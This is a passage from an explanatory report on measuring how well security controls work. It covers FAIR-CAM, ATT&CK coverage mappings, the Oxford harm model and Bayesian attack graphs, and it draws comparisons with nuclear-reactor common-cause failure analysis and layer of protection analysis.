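Other items combine several functions. PR.AC-1 covers issuing, managing, verifying, revoking and auditing the identities and credentials of devices, users and processes. An assessor may score the whole item 2 even if the firm is good at issuing credentials and bad at revoking them. An analyst who assigned the 2 to every function would miss that difference.

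The framework's categories can also group items with different effects. Its category for continuous monitoring includes both detecting malicious code (DE.CM-4), which can reveal an attack already under way, and scanning for vulnerabilities (DE.CM-8), which finds weak controls before anyone exploits them. Firms routinely average the scores for such items, which the Institute considers misleading.

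The scores are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank conditions from worse to better without measuring the distance between them, so a 4 need not mean twice the protection of a 2. An analyst must convert a score into a percentage, a duration or a sum of money to use it in FAIR-CAM. A 3 for log reviews might mean weekly reviews at one firm and monthly reviews at another. In the detection example above, that difference reduced the share of intrusions stopped in time from 54% to about 13%.

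Averages of ordinal scores also hide AND relations. A firm that scores 5 for visibility, 5 for monitoring and 1 for recognition averages 3.7, while a firm that scores 3 for each averages 3. If a 1 means that staff cannot recognise an attack, the first firm detects no attacks despite its higher average.

The volunteers' work can still show what a framework leaves out. For example, they found no item in the CIS Controls specifically about sources of threat intelligence. But linking an item to a function does not measure how well a control performs it. One volunteer, Daniel Stone of the consultancy Protiviti, told the 2022 session that the field needed more research on how effective controls are.

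### Tests against real losses

No published study appears to have compared FAIR-CAM forecasts with the losses that followed. According to the abstract of *Control Physiology*, the model has "so far remained theoretical". The 2025 standard recommends *backtesting* (comparing a model's results with past events) as one way to judge a risk model, but reports no backtest of FAIR-CAM. FAIR has a similar gap. In *Frequency modeling alone can’t validate a FAIR estimate*, the cyber risk company Resilience accepts FAIR's division of risk into factors but objects that it has no mechanism for continuing to test its estimates against something real.

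Some related models have been tested. In *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts*, the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, checks its published forecasts of how often cyber incidents occur. The software company Safe Security compared its model's estimates of attack costs with the losses that victims of eight attacks had disclosed. Neither exercise tests whether a model correctly predicts the effect of adding a control.

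Testing the firewall example would require many firms. For 1,000 firms matching the one in the example, the original calculation predicts about 22 losses in a year, while the version in which faults tend to coincide predicts 50. Researchers would also need to know the condition of each firm's firewall and application over time.

Parts of the model are easier to check. Faults in controls are far more common than large losses, so a firm can count them through audits and scans. The overview suggests, for example, that a firm restrict employees' ability to change settings and then measure whether its software becomes variant less often. A drop would show that the restriction improves reliability, but the firm would still have to estimate how much loss this prevents.

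### The dispute over estimates

Critics of FAIR in *Modelling cyber risk* argue that its results are only as reliable as its inputs, and that the inputs for cyber attacks are largely guesses. The article, written before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect, quotes Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, calling an estimate of the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess".

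A risk manager in the same article doubts that losses fall in proportion to improvements in controls. One employee who turns off the antivirus software can defeat a strong defence, and a large bank with weak defences may escape attack because criminals believe it is well protected. FAIR-CAM can represent both cases, since it treats employees as controls and includes attackers' beliefs about how hard an attack would be under deterrence. An analyst would still have to supply the probabilities, and criminals' beliefs are hard to measure.

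Jones replies that uncertainty is unavoidable and that firms exhaust themselves searching for perfect data. In *Attacking FAIR*, he argues that each additional piece of data improves an estimate by less than the one before. He has also urged banks to "get over this notion of precision" (*Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*). The overview uses a person's income to distinguish precision from accuracy. A figure of $745,322.78 is precise but may be wrong, while a range of $80,000 to $300,000 is accurate if it contains the true income. An analyst with poor data should therefore enter a wide range, though a range from 0% to 100% would be uninformative.

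Jones also answered David White of Axio, a company with its own risk model, who had written of "FAIR fatigue" among firms that tried the method. In *Jack Jones Rebuts ‘FAIR Fatigue’*, he contends that a manager can question an open model's assumptions but has to take a private model's results on trust. Jones has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of RiskLens, whose software uses FAIR. His argument is sound within limits. Openness makes errors easier to find, and the contradiction in the firewall example is visible only because the FAIR Institute published every step, but openness does not show that the forecasts are right.

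Wide ranges can be enough to decide whether to buy a control. In the firewall example, suppose the company believes that the yearly chance of a loss without the firewall is 3% to 20%, that the firewall would become variant one to six times a year, and that each fault would last 7 to 60 days. If the loss is still $10 million, the firewall reduces expected losses by about $111,000 to $1.96 million a year. The company should buy the firewall if it costs $50,000 a year, since even the lowest estimate exceeds that. If it costs $500,000 a year, the company needs better data before it can decide.

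Wide ranges cannot correct for a relation that the model omits. The range of $111,000 to $1.96 million depends on the assumption that the firewall and the application fail independently. If the firewall is always out of date when the application is flawed, it prevents no loss, and zero is outside the range.

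## Mapping control catalogues to attacks, assets and harm

The FAIR Institute has mapped the items in a control framework to the functions they perform. Analysts at CIS and at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, matched controls to the techniques attackers use. A group at the University of Oxford matched controls to a firm's assets and to the harm that follows a successful attack.

### ATT&CK and the mappings to it

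ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE created in 2013. It separates attackers' goals, called *tactics*, from their methods, called *techniques*. Getting into a network is a tactic, and phishing is one technique for doing it. MITRE compiles the entries from published reports of real attacks and records which criminal groups and malicious programs have used each technique. The techniques listed for a group called admin@338 include sending phishing emails, tricking the recipients into running malicious code and issuing commands through the command line.

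ATT&CK also suggests mitigations for many techniques. MITRE Engenuity's Center for Threat-Informed Defense judged which SP 800-53 controls would carry out these mitigations. Control AC-7, for example, limits consecutive failed logins, so the Center matched it to the technique of guessing passwords by brute force.

Each entry in this mapping is either yes or no. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, point out that the mapping does not show whether a control stops a technique completely or only some of the time, or whether it works alone or only together with other controls. In FAIR-CAM's terms, the mapping does not distinguish an OR relation from an AND relation.

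The CIS Community Defense Model does a similar job for the CIS Controls, but it starts from types of attack. CIS used Verizon's yearly data breach report and other sources to pick the five types it considered most important: web application hacking, misuse of access by insiders, malware, ransomware and targeted intrusions. For each type, its analysts listed the techniques an attacker would need. They then used ATT&CK's mitigations to find which *Safeguards* (the individual actions in the CIS Controls) would help against each technique. CIS says that in version 2.0, a technique counts as covered if a Safeguard can either mitigate or detect it.

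### How to calculate a coverage percentage

Mappings of this kind produce a simple statistic:

*coverage = techniques matched to at least one control in place ÷ all techniques on the list*

If the list has ten techniques and the firm's controls match eight of them, coverage is 80%. Adding another control that matches the same eight techniques leaves coverage at 80%, however much protection it adds.

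The latest coverage figures from CIS date from version 2.0 in 2021. They give separate results for *Implementation Group 1*, the set of basic measures that CIS advises every organisation to adopt first. This group has 56 of the 153 Safeguards, according to Government Technology's *CIS releases new data road maps to guide cyber upgrades*. CIS reports these results:

| Techniques on the list | Coverage by the 56 basic Safeguards | Coverage by all 153 |
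|---|---|---|
| All techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK | 74% | 86% |
| Those used in the five main types of attack | 77% | 91% |

CIS (2021) puts the coverage of the basic Safeguards at 77% for malware, 78% for ransomware, 83% for targeted intrusions, and 86% for both web application hacking and misuse by insiders. The combined figure is 77%, lower than the 82% average of these five, probably because many techniques appear in several types of attack but count only once in the combined list.

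The figures also depend on how CIS counts. CIS (2020) reported that all the Controls had a coverage of about 83% in version 1.0, and CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model* put the first implementation group at about 62%. The group's rise from 62% to 74% does not show that firms became safer. Between the two versions, CIS enlarged the group from 43 Safeguards to 56, extended its mapping to the narrower *sub-techniques* that ATT&CK lists under many techniques, and tightened its rules for what counts as a match. CIS has since updated the Controls themselves to version 8.1 (2024). CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), a June webinar, announced version 3.0 of the model for 2026, which will also show when each Safeguard acts during an attack.

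An analyst can also change the ranking of controls by changing the list. Rahman and Williams give a small example with five techniques and four attackers. Attacker 1 uses techniques 1 and 2, attacker 2 uses 3 and 4, attacker 3 uses 1 and 5, and attacker 4 uses only technique 1. One control covers techniques 1 and 2, and another covers 3, 4 and 5.

| Measure | Control for techniques 1 and 2 | Control for techniques 3, 4 and 5 |
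|---|---|---|
| Share of all techniques covered | 40% | 60% |
| Share of attackers with at least one technique covered | 75% | 50% |
| Average share of each attacker's techniques covered | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The second control covers more techniques, but the first does better against these attackers because three of the four use technique 1.

### Choosing controls by the techniques they cover

Rahman and Williams asked which SP 800-53 controls a firm should adopt first if it has none. They applied the Center's mapping to 298 controls, the 188 techniques in version 10 of ATT&CK, and 669 catalogued attackers (125 criminal groups and 544 malicious programs). Only 101 of the controls matched any technique, and 53 techniques had no matching control.

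They then gave each of the 101 controls six scores. Four measured coverage, including the three in the table above and the average share of techniques covered within each tactic. The fifth measured redundancy, and the sixth measured what they call mitigated risk. A clustering algorithm used the scores to divide the controls into two groups. One group had 20 controls that scored well on coverage and risk, and the other had the remaining 81.

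The 20 controls match 134 of the 135 techniques that have any match, whereas the other 81 match 111. On average, the 20 cover 72% of the techniques an attacker uses, compared with 54% for the 81. The 20 include account management, secure configuration, vulnerability scanning, protection against malicious code and system monitoring. Rahman and Williams recommend that organisations without any controls start with these 20.

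Their risk score looks like the loss equation, since it multiplies the likelihood of a technique by its severity. Likelihood is the share of catalogued attackers that use the technique, so a group that has struck once counts as much as one that strikes every week. Severity is

*severity = C × e^(−h/8)*

where *C* is the number of tactics whose techniques appear alongside this one, and *h* is the average chance that such a pairing does not occur. In one of their examples, two groups both use the command line. They combine it with techniques from four tactics, each with a likelihood of one half, so its severity is 4 × e^(−0.5/8), or 3.76. Since *h* lies between 0 and 1, the exponential term never lowers the result by more than 12%. Severity is therefore close to a plain count of tactics, and no victim's loss enters into it.

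Each technique's risk also counts in full for every control matched to it. The ten highest control scores add up to about 60, but the total risk of all 188 techniques is at most 52. A firm that added up the scores of its controls would conclude that it had removed more risk than existed.

The redundancy score doesn't show whether controls can replace one another or must be used together. It gives the average number of other controls that match the same techniques, and Rahman and Williams interpret a high score as meaning that a control has many alternatives. But they also note that a technique with many matching controls may require several of them at once. For example, the technique of finding passwords left in unprotected places has 35 matching controls. A firm can skip most of them if any one would stop the technique, but if it takes ten together, a firm with nine has little protection,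 even though its coverage is the same. The method also leaves out the cost of each control, a limit Rahman and Williams acknowledge.

### Why coverage is not loss prevented

System monitoring alone matches 120 of the 188 techniques (64%), and all 298 controls together match 135 (72%). If coverage measured protection, a firm that already monitored its systems could gain only eight percentage points from all the other controls combined, including backups, access limits and software updates. The second-ranked control, secure configuration settings, matches 111 techniques but can add at most 15 to those that monitoring covers.

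The opposite mistake is to take 80% coverage as 80% less loss. Suppose that attacks cost a firm $1 million a year, that attackers use ten techniques, and that the firm's controls cover eight of them. The loss prevented then depends on facts that the percentage omits:

- If each attack uses one technique and the two uncovered techniques cause $600,000 of the loss, perfect controls prevent 40% of losses.
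- If those controls stop the covered techniques only half of the time, they prevent 20%.
- If every attack has to pass through one particular covered technique, and a control always stops it, the firm prevents all of its losses.

Attackers can also switch techniques. If a filter blocks malicious attachments, an attacker can send a malicious link instead and may cause the same loss. As firms cover some techniques, attackers use the others more, and a catalogue of past attacks does not show how much more.

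Gaps in coverage are an equally poor guide to loss. The most common technique without a matching control is collecting information about the computer, which 42% of the catalogued attackers do. An attacker who learns which operating system a machine runs has not yet harmed anyone, and a control at a later step may still stop the attack. Another 17 techniques concern preparation, such as researching the target, and only one of them has a matching control. Rahman and Williams regard controls against preparation as practically infeasible because much of it happens outside the victim's network, where the victim has little influence.

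Some useful controls barely appear in such a mapping. According to Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, ATT&CK may not include basic Safeguards such as keeping an inventory of equipment, even though other Safeguards cannot work without them. The Center's analysts, however, matched a similar inventory control in SP 800-53 to several techniques, and Rahman and Williams include it among the 20 controls they recommend. Whether an inventory "covers" an attack depends on how an analyst treats controls that act through other controls.

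The full set of CIS Safeguards covers 86% of ATT&CK by CIS's count, while the much longer SP 800-53 covers 72% by Rahman and Williams's count. These figures are not evidence that the shorter list protects better, because CIS also counted sub-techniques and matched the Safeguards to ATT&CK itself.

### The Oxford model: from assets to harm

An attack technique causes a loss only if it reaches something of value, so *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls* (Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues, 2016) starts from what a firm owns. The insurer Novae sponsored the study, which examines the value of complying with a control framework. The study counts a control as effective if it reduces the harm an attack does to the firm.

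Their model has three levels, with eight relations connecting its parts. The first level is the firm's *assets*, including equipment, data, people, business routines such as payroll, and intangible things such as reputation. The second is *cyber-harm*, which may be physical or digital, economic, psychological, reputational or social. The third is *cyber value-at-risk*, which expresses the harm as a distribution of monetary losses over a period.

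| Relation | What it links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CONTAINS | Asset to asset | A file server contains customer data |
| INTERACTS WITH | Asset to asset | A workstation uses the file server |
| HARM | Asset to harm | A break-in at the server exposes the data |
| TRIGGERS | Harm to harm | The exposure damages the firm's reputation |
| AMPLIFIES | Harm to harm | Departing customers add to the cost of fines |
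| PROTECTS | Control to asset | Antivirus software protects a workstation |
| MITIGATES | Control to harm | A backup limits the harm from lost data |
| DEPENDS ON | Control to control | Incident response depends on monitoring |

The chains of harm can represent controls that reduce losses after a break-in. In one example, an intruder compromises a server and reads customer data, which leads to fines, lost customers and a damaged reputation. Encryption reduces the fines, and incident response limits the damage to reputation. The Gordon–Loeb model cannot represent either effect because it holds the cost of a breach fixed.

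The Oxford group based the chains on real cases. When attackers leaked data from Sony Pictures in 2014, the company faced response costs, lower profits and damaged relationships, while its employees faced extortion and identity theft. Employees then sued, so the harm to them became a further cost to Sony. A conventional risk analysis would probably have covered the leak and its direct costs but not the employees' distress or the theft of their identities. In 2013, the retailer Target had detection tools and a security operations centre but did not escalate the warnings or respond to them adequately. Agrafiotis and colleagues report that the harms that followed included the loss of customer data, lawsuits, the departure of the chief executive and a fall in profits of about half.

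The model also judges how exposed each asset is by rating it on scales such as connected to isolated, or common to bespoke. Agrafiotis and colleagues call the common-to-bespoke scale the most important, but they could not settle which end is riskier. Widely used software attracts more attackers than custom-built software, but it also gets more security updates and more people check it for flaws.

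### Turning harm into value-at-risk

The Oxford group propose estimating the loss from a data breach using past cases. An analyst divides the cost of each past breach by the number of records lost, then multiplies the result by the number of records the firm holds. A breach that cost $2 million and exposed 100,000 records would suggest a loss of $10 million for a firm with 500,000 records. Repeating this for many breaches gives a distribution of possible losses. The method assumes that cost rises in proportion to the number of records and that the intruder takes all of the firm's records.

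This distribution describes the loss from a successful attack. The analyst also needs the probability that an attack succeeds, which depends on the attacker's abilities and motives and on the firm's controls. In the model, each control changes either that probability or the size of the loss, and a simulation combines the two.

Combining several kinds of loss at one firm raises a further problem. Agrafiotis and colleagues mention adding the separate values-at-risk as the simplest method, but they warn that values-at-risk cannot be added reliably. For example, suppose a firm faces two independent losses of $10 million, each with a 4% chance in a given year, and value-at-risk is the loss with at most a 5% chance of being exceeded. Each loss alone has a value-at-risk of zero, because 4% is below 5%, so the two values add up to zero. But the chance that at least one loss occurs is 7.84%, so the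 value-at-risk for the pair is $10 million. To avoid this error, the analyst has to combine the loss distributions before calculating the value-at-risk.

Losses from different harms are harder to combine when the harms are linked. If a breach triggers both fines and the loss of customers, the two costs tend to arrive in the same year, and treating them as independent would underestimate how often very bad years occur.

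### What the Oxford group found about evidence

Agrafiotis and colleagues discussed the model with security and insurance professionals in interviews and focus groups. The participants had a clear idea of their critical assets, and the model included all of these assets and the vast majority of the harms they named. This supports the model's categories but not its estimates of loss. The participants generally had not considered the full range of harms that can follow from other harms and had no well-defined way to measure them.

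Firms chose some controls to address particular risks, but regulation, legislation and general worries in their industry also influenced their choices. Many did not know how to measure whether a control worked. Records of which firms have a control may therefore partly reflect which firms had to install it, and this matters when comparing their losses.

The group also found "little scientific evidence" in the literature of clear ways to measure effectiveness. One exception was a test of the UK's Cyber Essentials controls against sampled vulnerabilities. The group considered most of the other evidence too general or too closely tied to one product. An example of evidence that is too general is the Australian Signals Directorate's claim that four controls mitigate at least 85% of intrusion techniques, which is a coverage percentage. For controls meant to keep attackers out altogether, the group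 wrote that no data existed for assigning a probability of success, so an analyst could only try different probabilities and see how much the result changed.

The 2016 model is therefore a plan for a calculation, and the report doesn't estimate the loss that any control prevents. The group proposed building a prototype with estimated probabilities and collecting better ones through software sensors inside firms. They also saw a risk in adjusting controls to predicted threats, because an attacker who can anticipate the response can stage a decoy attack and strike elsewhere.

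### Drawing dependence as a graph

The Oxford group also studied how the 20 CIS Critical Security Controls, as the CIS Controls were then called, depend on one another. They read each recommended action and noted whether its success required another control. They drew the results as a *dependency graph*, with a point for each control and an arrow wherever one control relies on another.

The inventory of devices, the inventory of software and secure configuration, all near the start of the list, each support more than twelve other controls. The maintenance and analysis of audit logs, sixth on the list, supports the most. Account monitoring, at number 16, supports more than ten. Agrafiotis and colleagues infer that these controls are especially valuable as a foundation. They also note that if a basic control leaves risk in place, the controls that rely on it inherit that risk.

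The graph shows which controls depend on each other but not how strongly, so estimating the size of the effect requires more numbers. Suppose a firm's inventory lists 95% of its computers, and the firm installs updates and monitoring software only on those. On the listed machines, updating fails to remove a flaw 10% of the time and monitoring misses 10% of intrusions, independently of each other. On the unlisted machines, both controls always fail.

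An attack on a randomly chosen computer then gets past both controls in 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, of cases. Each control fails 14.5% of the time, so an analyst who multiplied the two rates would expect both to fail in only 2.1% of cases. Halving the gap in the inventory, from 5% to 2.5% of computers, reduces double failures by about two fifths, from 6% to 3.5%, even though the inventory itself stops no attacks.

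Some controls depend on things outside the framework. A weekly scan for weaknesses relies on the scanner being up to date and correctly configured, and a rule to block known malicious addresses relies on a list that someone else maintains. If many firms subscribe to the same list, an error in it weakens all of them at once.

### One control on two steps of an attack

Unlike a dependency graph, which maps the controls, an *attack graph* maps the routes an attacker could take. Its points are the positions an attacker can reach, such as access to an employee's computer, and its arrows lead from each position to those the attacker can reach next. A *Bayesian attack graph* turns this into a Bayesian network by giving each step a probability.

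Suppose that an attacker needs three steps to steal customer data from a firm:

1. Log in with an employee's stolen password. A login check stops 80% of attempts.
2. Move from the employee's computer to the file server. Monitoring catches 90% of intruders at this step.
3. Copy the data out of the network. The same monitoring catches 90% of intruders here too.

Attackers try this 50 times a year, and each success costs $1 million. An analyst who treats the monitoring as two independent controls multiplies 20% by 10% twice, and gets a 0.2% chance of success and an expected annual loss of $100,000.

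But the firm has one monitoring system, and it may miss both steps for the same reason. Suppose the system is off 5% of the time and, when it is on, misses each step independently with probability 1/19. It still misses 10% of intruders at each step (5% + 95% × 1/19). But it misses both steps with probability 5% + 95% × (1/19)², or about 5.3%, which is more than five times the 1% in the first calculation. In the extreme case, the system always misses the third step when it has missed the second, so it misses both 10% of the time.

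| Assumption about the monitoring | Both steps missed | Attack succeeds | Expected annual loss | Loss prevented by a separate filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent controls | 1% | 0.2% | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| One system, off 5% of the time | 5.3% | 1.05% | $526,000 | $474,000 |
| One system, misses both steps or neither | 10% | 2% | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |

The last column shows how the error can lead to a bad purchasing decision. The firm could add a filter on outgoing data that stops 90% of thefts at the third step and shares no parts or staff with the monitoring. If the filter costs $200,000 a year, the analyst who counted the monitoring twice would reject it because it appears to prevent only $90,000 of loss. If the monitoring is off 5% of the time, the filter actually prevents $474,000.

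A Bayesian attack graph avoids the double count by giving the condition of the monitoring system its own node, with arrows to both steps. The firm can also use the graph during an attack. If staff discover that an intruder reached the file server without setting off an alarm, the probability that the monitoring is off rises from 5% to 50%. The chance that it will also miss the data theft rises from 10% to about 53%, so staff should not rely on it to catch the intruder.

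Mappings to ATT&CK make the double count easy to make. System monitoring matches 120 of the 188 techniques, so an attack that uses several of them will often meet the same control repeatedly, and the mapping lists it each time. To find the error, the firm would have to test whole attacks or record when its monitoring is off. Testing each step separately would not reveal it, because the monitoring misses 10% of intruders at each step in all three rows of the table.

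## Redundant safety systems in nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors rely on *redundancy*, which means installing more safety equipment than the job needs, such as two emergency pumps where one would be enough. Engineers have studied cases where such equipment fails together since the 1970s, and they have decades of records to estimate how often this happens. They use *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) to estimate how often the equipment will fail when needed and how much damage will follow.

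### From a broken pipe to a damaged core

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts from an *initiating event*, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and uses an *event tree* to lay out what could happen next. The tree splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. Every path ends either in a safe shutdown or in damage to the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel.

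The probabilities at these splits come from *fault trees*, as explained in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group. A fault tree starts from a system failure, such as "no water reaches the core", and works back to the smaller faults that could cause it. An OR gate joins faults that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins faults that must all occur.

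Suppose that a small pipe breaks once in 100 years of operation and cooling water escapes. Emergency pumps must inject more water, and another system must then carry away the heat that the fuel still produces after shutdown. The plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 100. Both pumps depend on a single valve, which sticks shut one time in 10,000. The fault tree for injection therefore has an OR gate that joins the stuck valve to an AND gate for the two pumps. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so injection fails about 2 times in 10,000. The heat removal system fails 5 times in 10,000. (All of these numbers are invented.)

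A *reactor-year* is one year of operation by one reactor. In a million reactor-years, the plant can expect 10,000 such pipe breaks:

| Water injection | Heat removal | Result | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Safe shutdown | 9,993 |
| Works | Fails | Core damage | 5 |
| Fails | Makes no difference | Core damage | 2 |

The pipe break therefore damages the core 7 times in a million reactor-years. An analyst repeats the calculation for every other initiating event, adds up the results, and can then estimate how much radiation would escape and whom it would harm. This is the loss equation with a more detailed middle term. The analyst can also use the trees to compare improvements. Perfect pumps would prevent only one of the seven cases of core damage, while a perfect heat removal system would prevent five.

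### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, was the first full assessment of this kind. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had sponsored the study and also promoted nuclear power. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely.

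No large commercial reactor had had a meltdown, so there were no past meltdowns from which to estimate the risk. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in 1972 to calculate the probabilities of many chains of component failures and add them up. The three-year, $3 million project estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

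Dependence between failures was one of the hardest parts to estimate, and an appendix to the study describes techniques for bounding its effect. For the two pumps above, the probability that both fail is one in 10,000 if their failures are independent and one in 100 if they always coincide. Where the study's analysts had little other information, they took the geometric mean of the two bounds, here one in 1,000. That figure is a compromise and is not based on evidence about pumps.

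In 1977 the NRC appointed an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also criticised the executive summary for its "soothing tones". The NRC accepted these findings and disavowed the summary.

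The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, had reviewed the same study and agreed with most of the committee's points. But *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, they were off by a factor of less than four.

In March 1979, two months after the NRC's decision, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. The study's probabilities were still in doubt, but it had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, inspections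 and new designs.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Two pumps can fail together because the same mechanic assembled both wrongly, they have the same manufacturing defect, or they stand in the same flooded room. Analysts can include some shared causes, like the valve in the example, in the fault tree, but they cannot list them all. The *beta-factor model* represents the rest with a single number.

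Let *Q* be the probability that one unit fails when needed. The model assumes that a share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the units at once, while the remaining failures are independent. For *n* identical units, any one of which is enough,

*probability that all units fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n*

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that every unit fails separately. With *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared failure has a probability of 0.001. The probability that two pumps fail separately at the same time is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 for independent pumps.

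| Identical units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third pump reduces the risk of losing all the pumps by only 7%, because a shared failure would disable the third pump too. Halving β to 0.05 would reduce the risk of losing both pumps by 45%, and might need only a change in procedure, such as having different mechanics service the two pumps.

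In the pipe-break example, setting β to 0.1 raises injection failures from 2 to nearly 12 per million reactor-years, and core damage from 7 to about 17. The pumps account for almost 11 of those 17 cases, compared with one of the 7 when the analyst assumed they fail independently. An engineer who relied on the first calculation would have worked on heat removal instead of the pumps, which are the larger source of risk.

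A plant should consider the same numbers when deciding what to do after one pump fails. With β = 0.1, the chance that the other will also fail is about 11%, compared with 1% if the pumps were independent. That chance depends on why the first pump failed. If a forklift hit it, the other is probably fine, but if someone used the wrong grease, the other may contain it too. When NRC inspectors judge how serious a plant's error was, they use a higher probability of common-cause failure if the error could have affected every redundant unit. In the agency's experience, this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the risk.

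### Estimating β from operating records

β comes from counting failures. Suppose the records of plants with two identical pumps contain 90 events in which one pump failed alone and 5 in which both failed from the same cause. These events include 100 pump failures, of which 10 were shared, so β is 10/100, or 0.1.

Idaho National Laboratory staff search three collections of failure reports from commercial plants for the NRC, enter the relevant events in a database and code them, according to NRC guidance. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives estimates for common-cause failures (CCFs) based on data through 2020. The update used the most recent 15 years of data to reflect current performance, according to the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*.

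Shared failures are rare, so classifying a few events differently can change the estimated risk. Two pumps may fail a week apart, or one may fail while the other is only leaking, and an analyst must decide whether to count the event as a shared failure. If two of the five double failures in the example turned out to be coincidences, β would fall to 0.06 and the chance of losing both pumps would fall from 1.08 to 0.69 in 1,000. Analysts pool data from many plants to get enough events, but the pooled estimate of β will be too low for a plant with unusually poor maintenance.

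Analysts must also decide which components to group together. The NRC's models put components in one *common-cause group* if they are similar enough, for instance in manufacturer, maintenance or environment, to have a high potential for shared failure. NRC staff have warned that the models could overestimate common-cause failure because of uncertainty in how they define these groups and how they treat failures shared by several reactors at one site. The models can therefore either overestimate or underestimate common-cause failure.

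Another weakness of the beta-factor model is its assumption that a shared cause always disables every unit. In a system with three or more units, a shared cause may disable only some of them, such as two out of four. The laboratory therefore publishes *alpha factors*, which give the share of failure events that involve exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on.

Data on pairs of units cannot replace these counts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on automated security checks, proves that two models can have the same average failure rate for every unit and the same correlation between every pair, yet give different chances that at least one unit works. For example, if each control fails one time in 100 and any two have a correlation of 0.1, a given pair fails together about 1.1 times in 1,000 under both of the paper's models. In the first model, conditions vary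 gradually from good to bad, and three controls all fail about 2 times in 10,000. In the second, a rare condition disables everything, and all three fail about once in 1,000. Five controls all fail about once in 60,000 under the first model and about once in 1,000 under the second. An organisation that tested its controls only two at a time could not tell which model applied.

### Different designs instead of more copies

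Engineers guard against common-cause failures with *diversity*, which means using different kinds of equipment to do the same job. A plant might back up its electric pumps with a steam-driven pump, so that a power cut cannot stop them all.

A backup of a different design does not have to be very reliable to help. Suppose the plant with two electric pumps adds a steam pump that fails one time in 20, five times as often as an electric one. If the steam pump fails independently of the electric pumps, all three fail together about one time in 18,500. With a third electric pump instead, all three would still fail together about one time in 1,000.

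A pump of a different design may still share a weakness with the others. If one in ten of the common causes that disable both electric pumps also disables the steam pump, all three fail about once in 6,700 times. The steam pump is still far more useful than another electric pump, but it provides less than half the protection the first calculation suggested.

At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011, backup power failed at some reactors and worked at others. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Many of the generators needed seawater for cooling, but three were air-cooled. Two of these survived but could not deliver power because the flood had ruined the electrical equipment connecting them to the reactors. The third stood on higher ground, where its connections stayed dry, and it kept two reactors from overheating.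 Three other reactors at the plant melted down.

Diversity also means that staff have to learn more kinds of equipment and stock more spare parts, so they may make more mistakes. A plant that already has a good steam pump may gain more from testing it often than from buying a third design.

### Layers of protection in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries often use a simpler method, *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each protective layer. If the result is above the frequency the company will tolerate, the plant needs another layer. The analyst rounds most inputs to a power of ten.

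Only the failure probabilities of *independent protection layers* may be multiplied. Each layer must be able to stop the accident on its own and work regardless of the initiating event and the state of the other layers. The plant must also be able to verify the layer's performance through tests or audits.

Suppose the controller on a tank of flammable liquid fails once every ten years and lets the tank overfill. An alarm then alerts an operator, who fails to act one time in ten. A separate shut-off valve with its own sensor fails one time in 100. Multiplying these three figures gives one overflow in 10,000 years. But the alarm uses the same level sensor as the controller, so a stuck sensor can both cause the overfilling and keep the alarm silent. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) therefore leaves the alarm out of the calculation, and the estimate becomes one overflow in 1,000 years.

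This estimate is probably too high. If the sensor causes only half of the controller's failures, the alarm still helps with the other half, and the tank overflows about once in 1,800 years. An analyst who uses the rule accepts that error to avoid estimating the dependence. In the attack graph example, the monitoring system had two chances to catch the same intruder. Under the rule, the analyst would count only one of them, and the expected annual loss would be $1 million, the most cautious of the example's three figures.

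LOPA can also underestimate risk. Once two layers qualify as independent, the analyst multiplies their failure probabilities, even though the same technician may calibrate both sensors with the same faulty instrument. Adding a small β for each pair of layers would correct this, but the analyst would then have to estimate β, which the independence rule was meant to avoid.

### Predicted and actual accidents

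The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which would produce about one core melt at the rate in the 1975 study. Much of a large power reactor's core has melted in three accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the expected number were one, the probability of three or more accidents would be about 8%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole. EPRI's limit of a factor of four would allow for four core melts.

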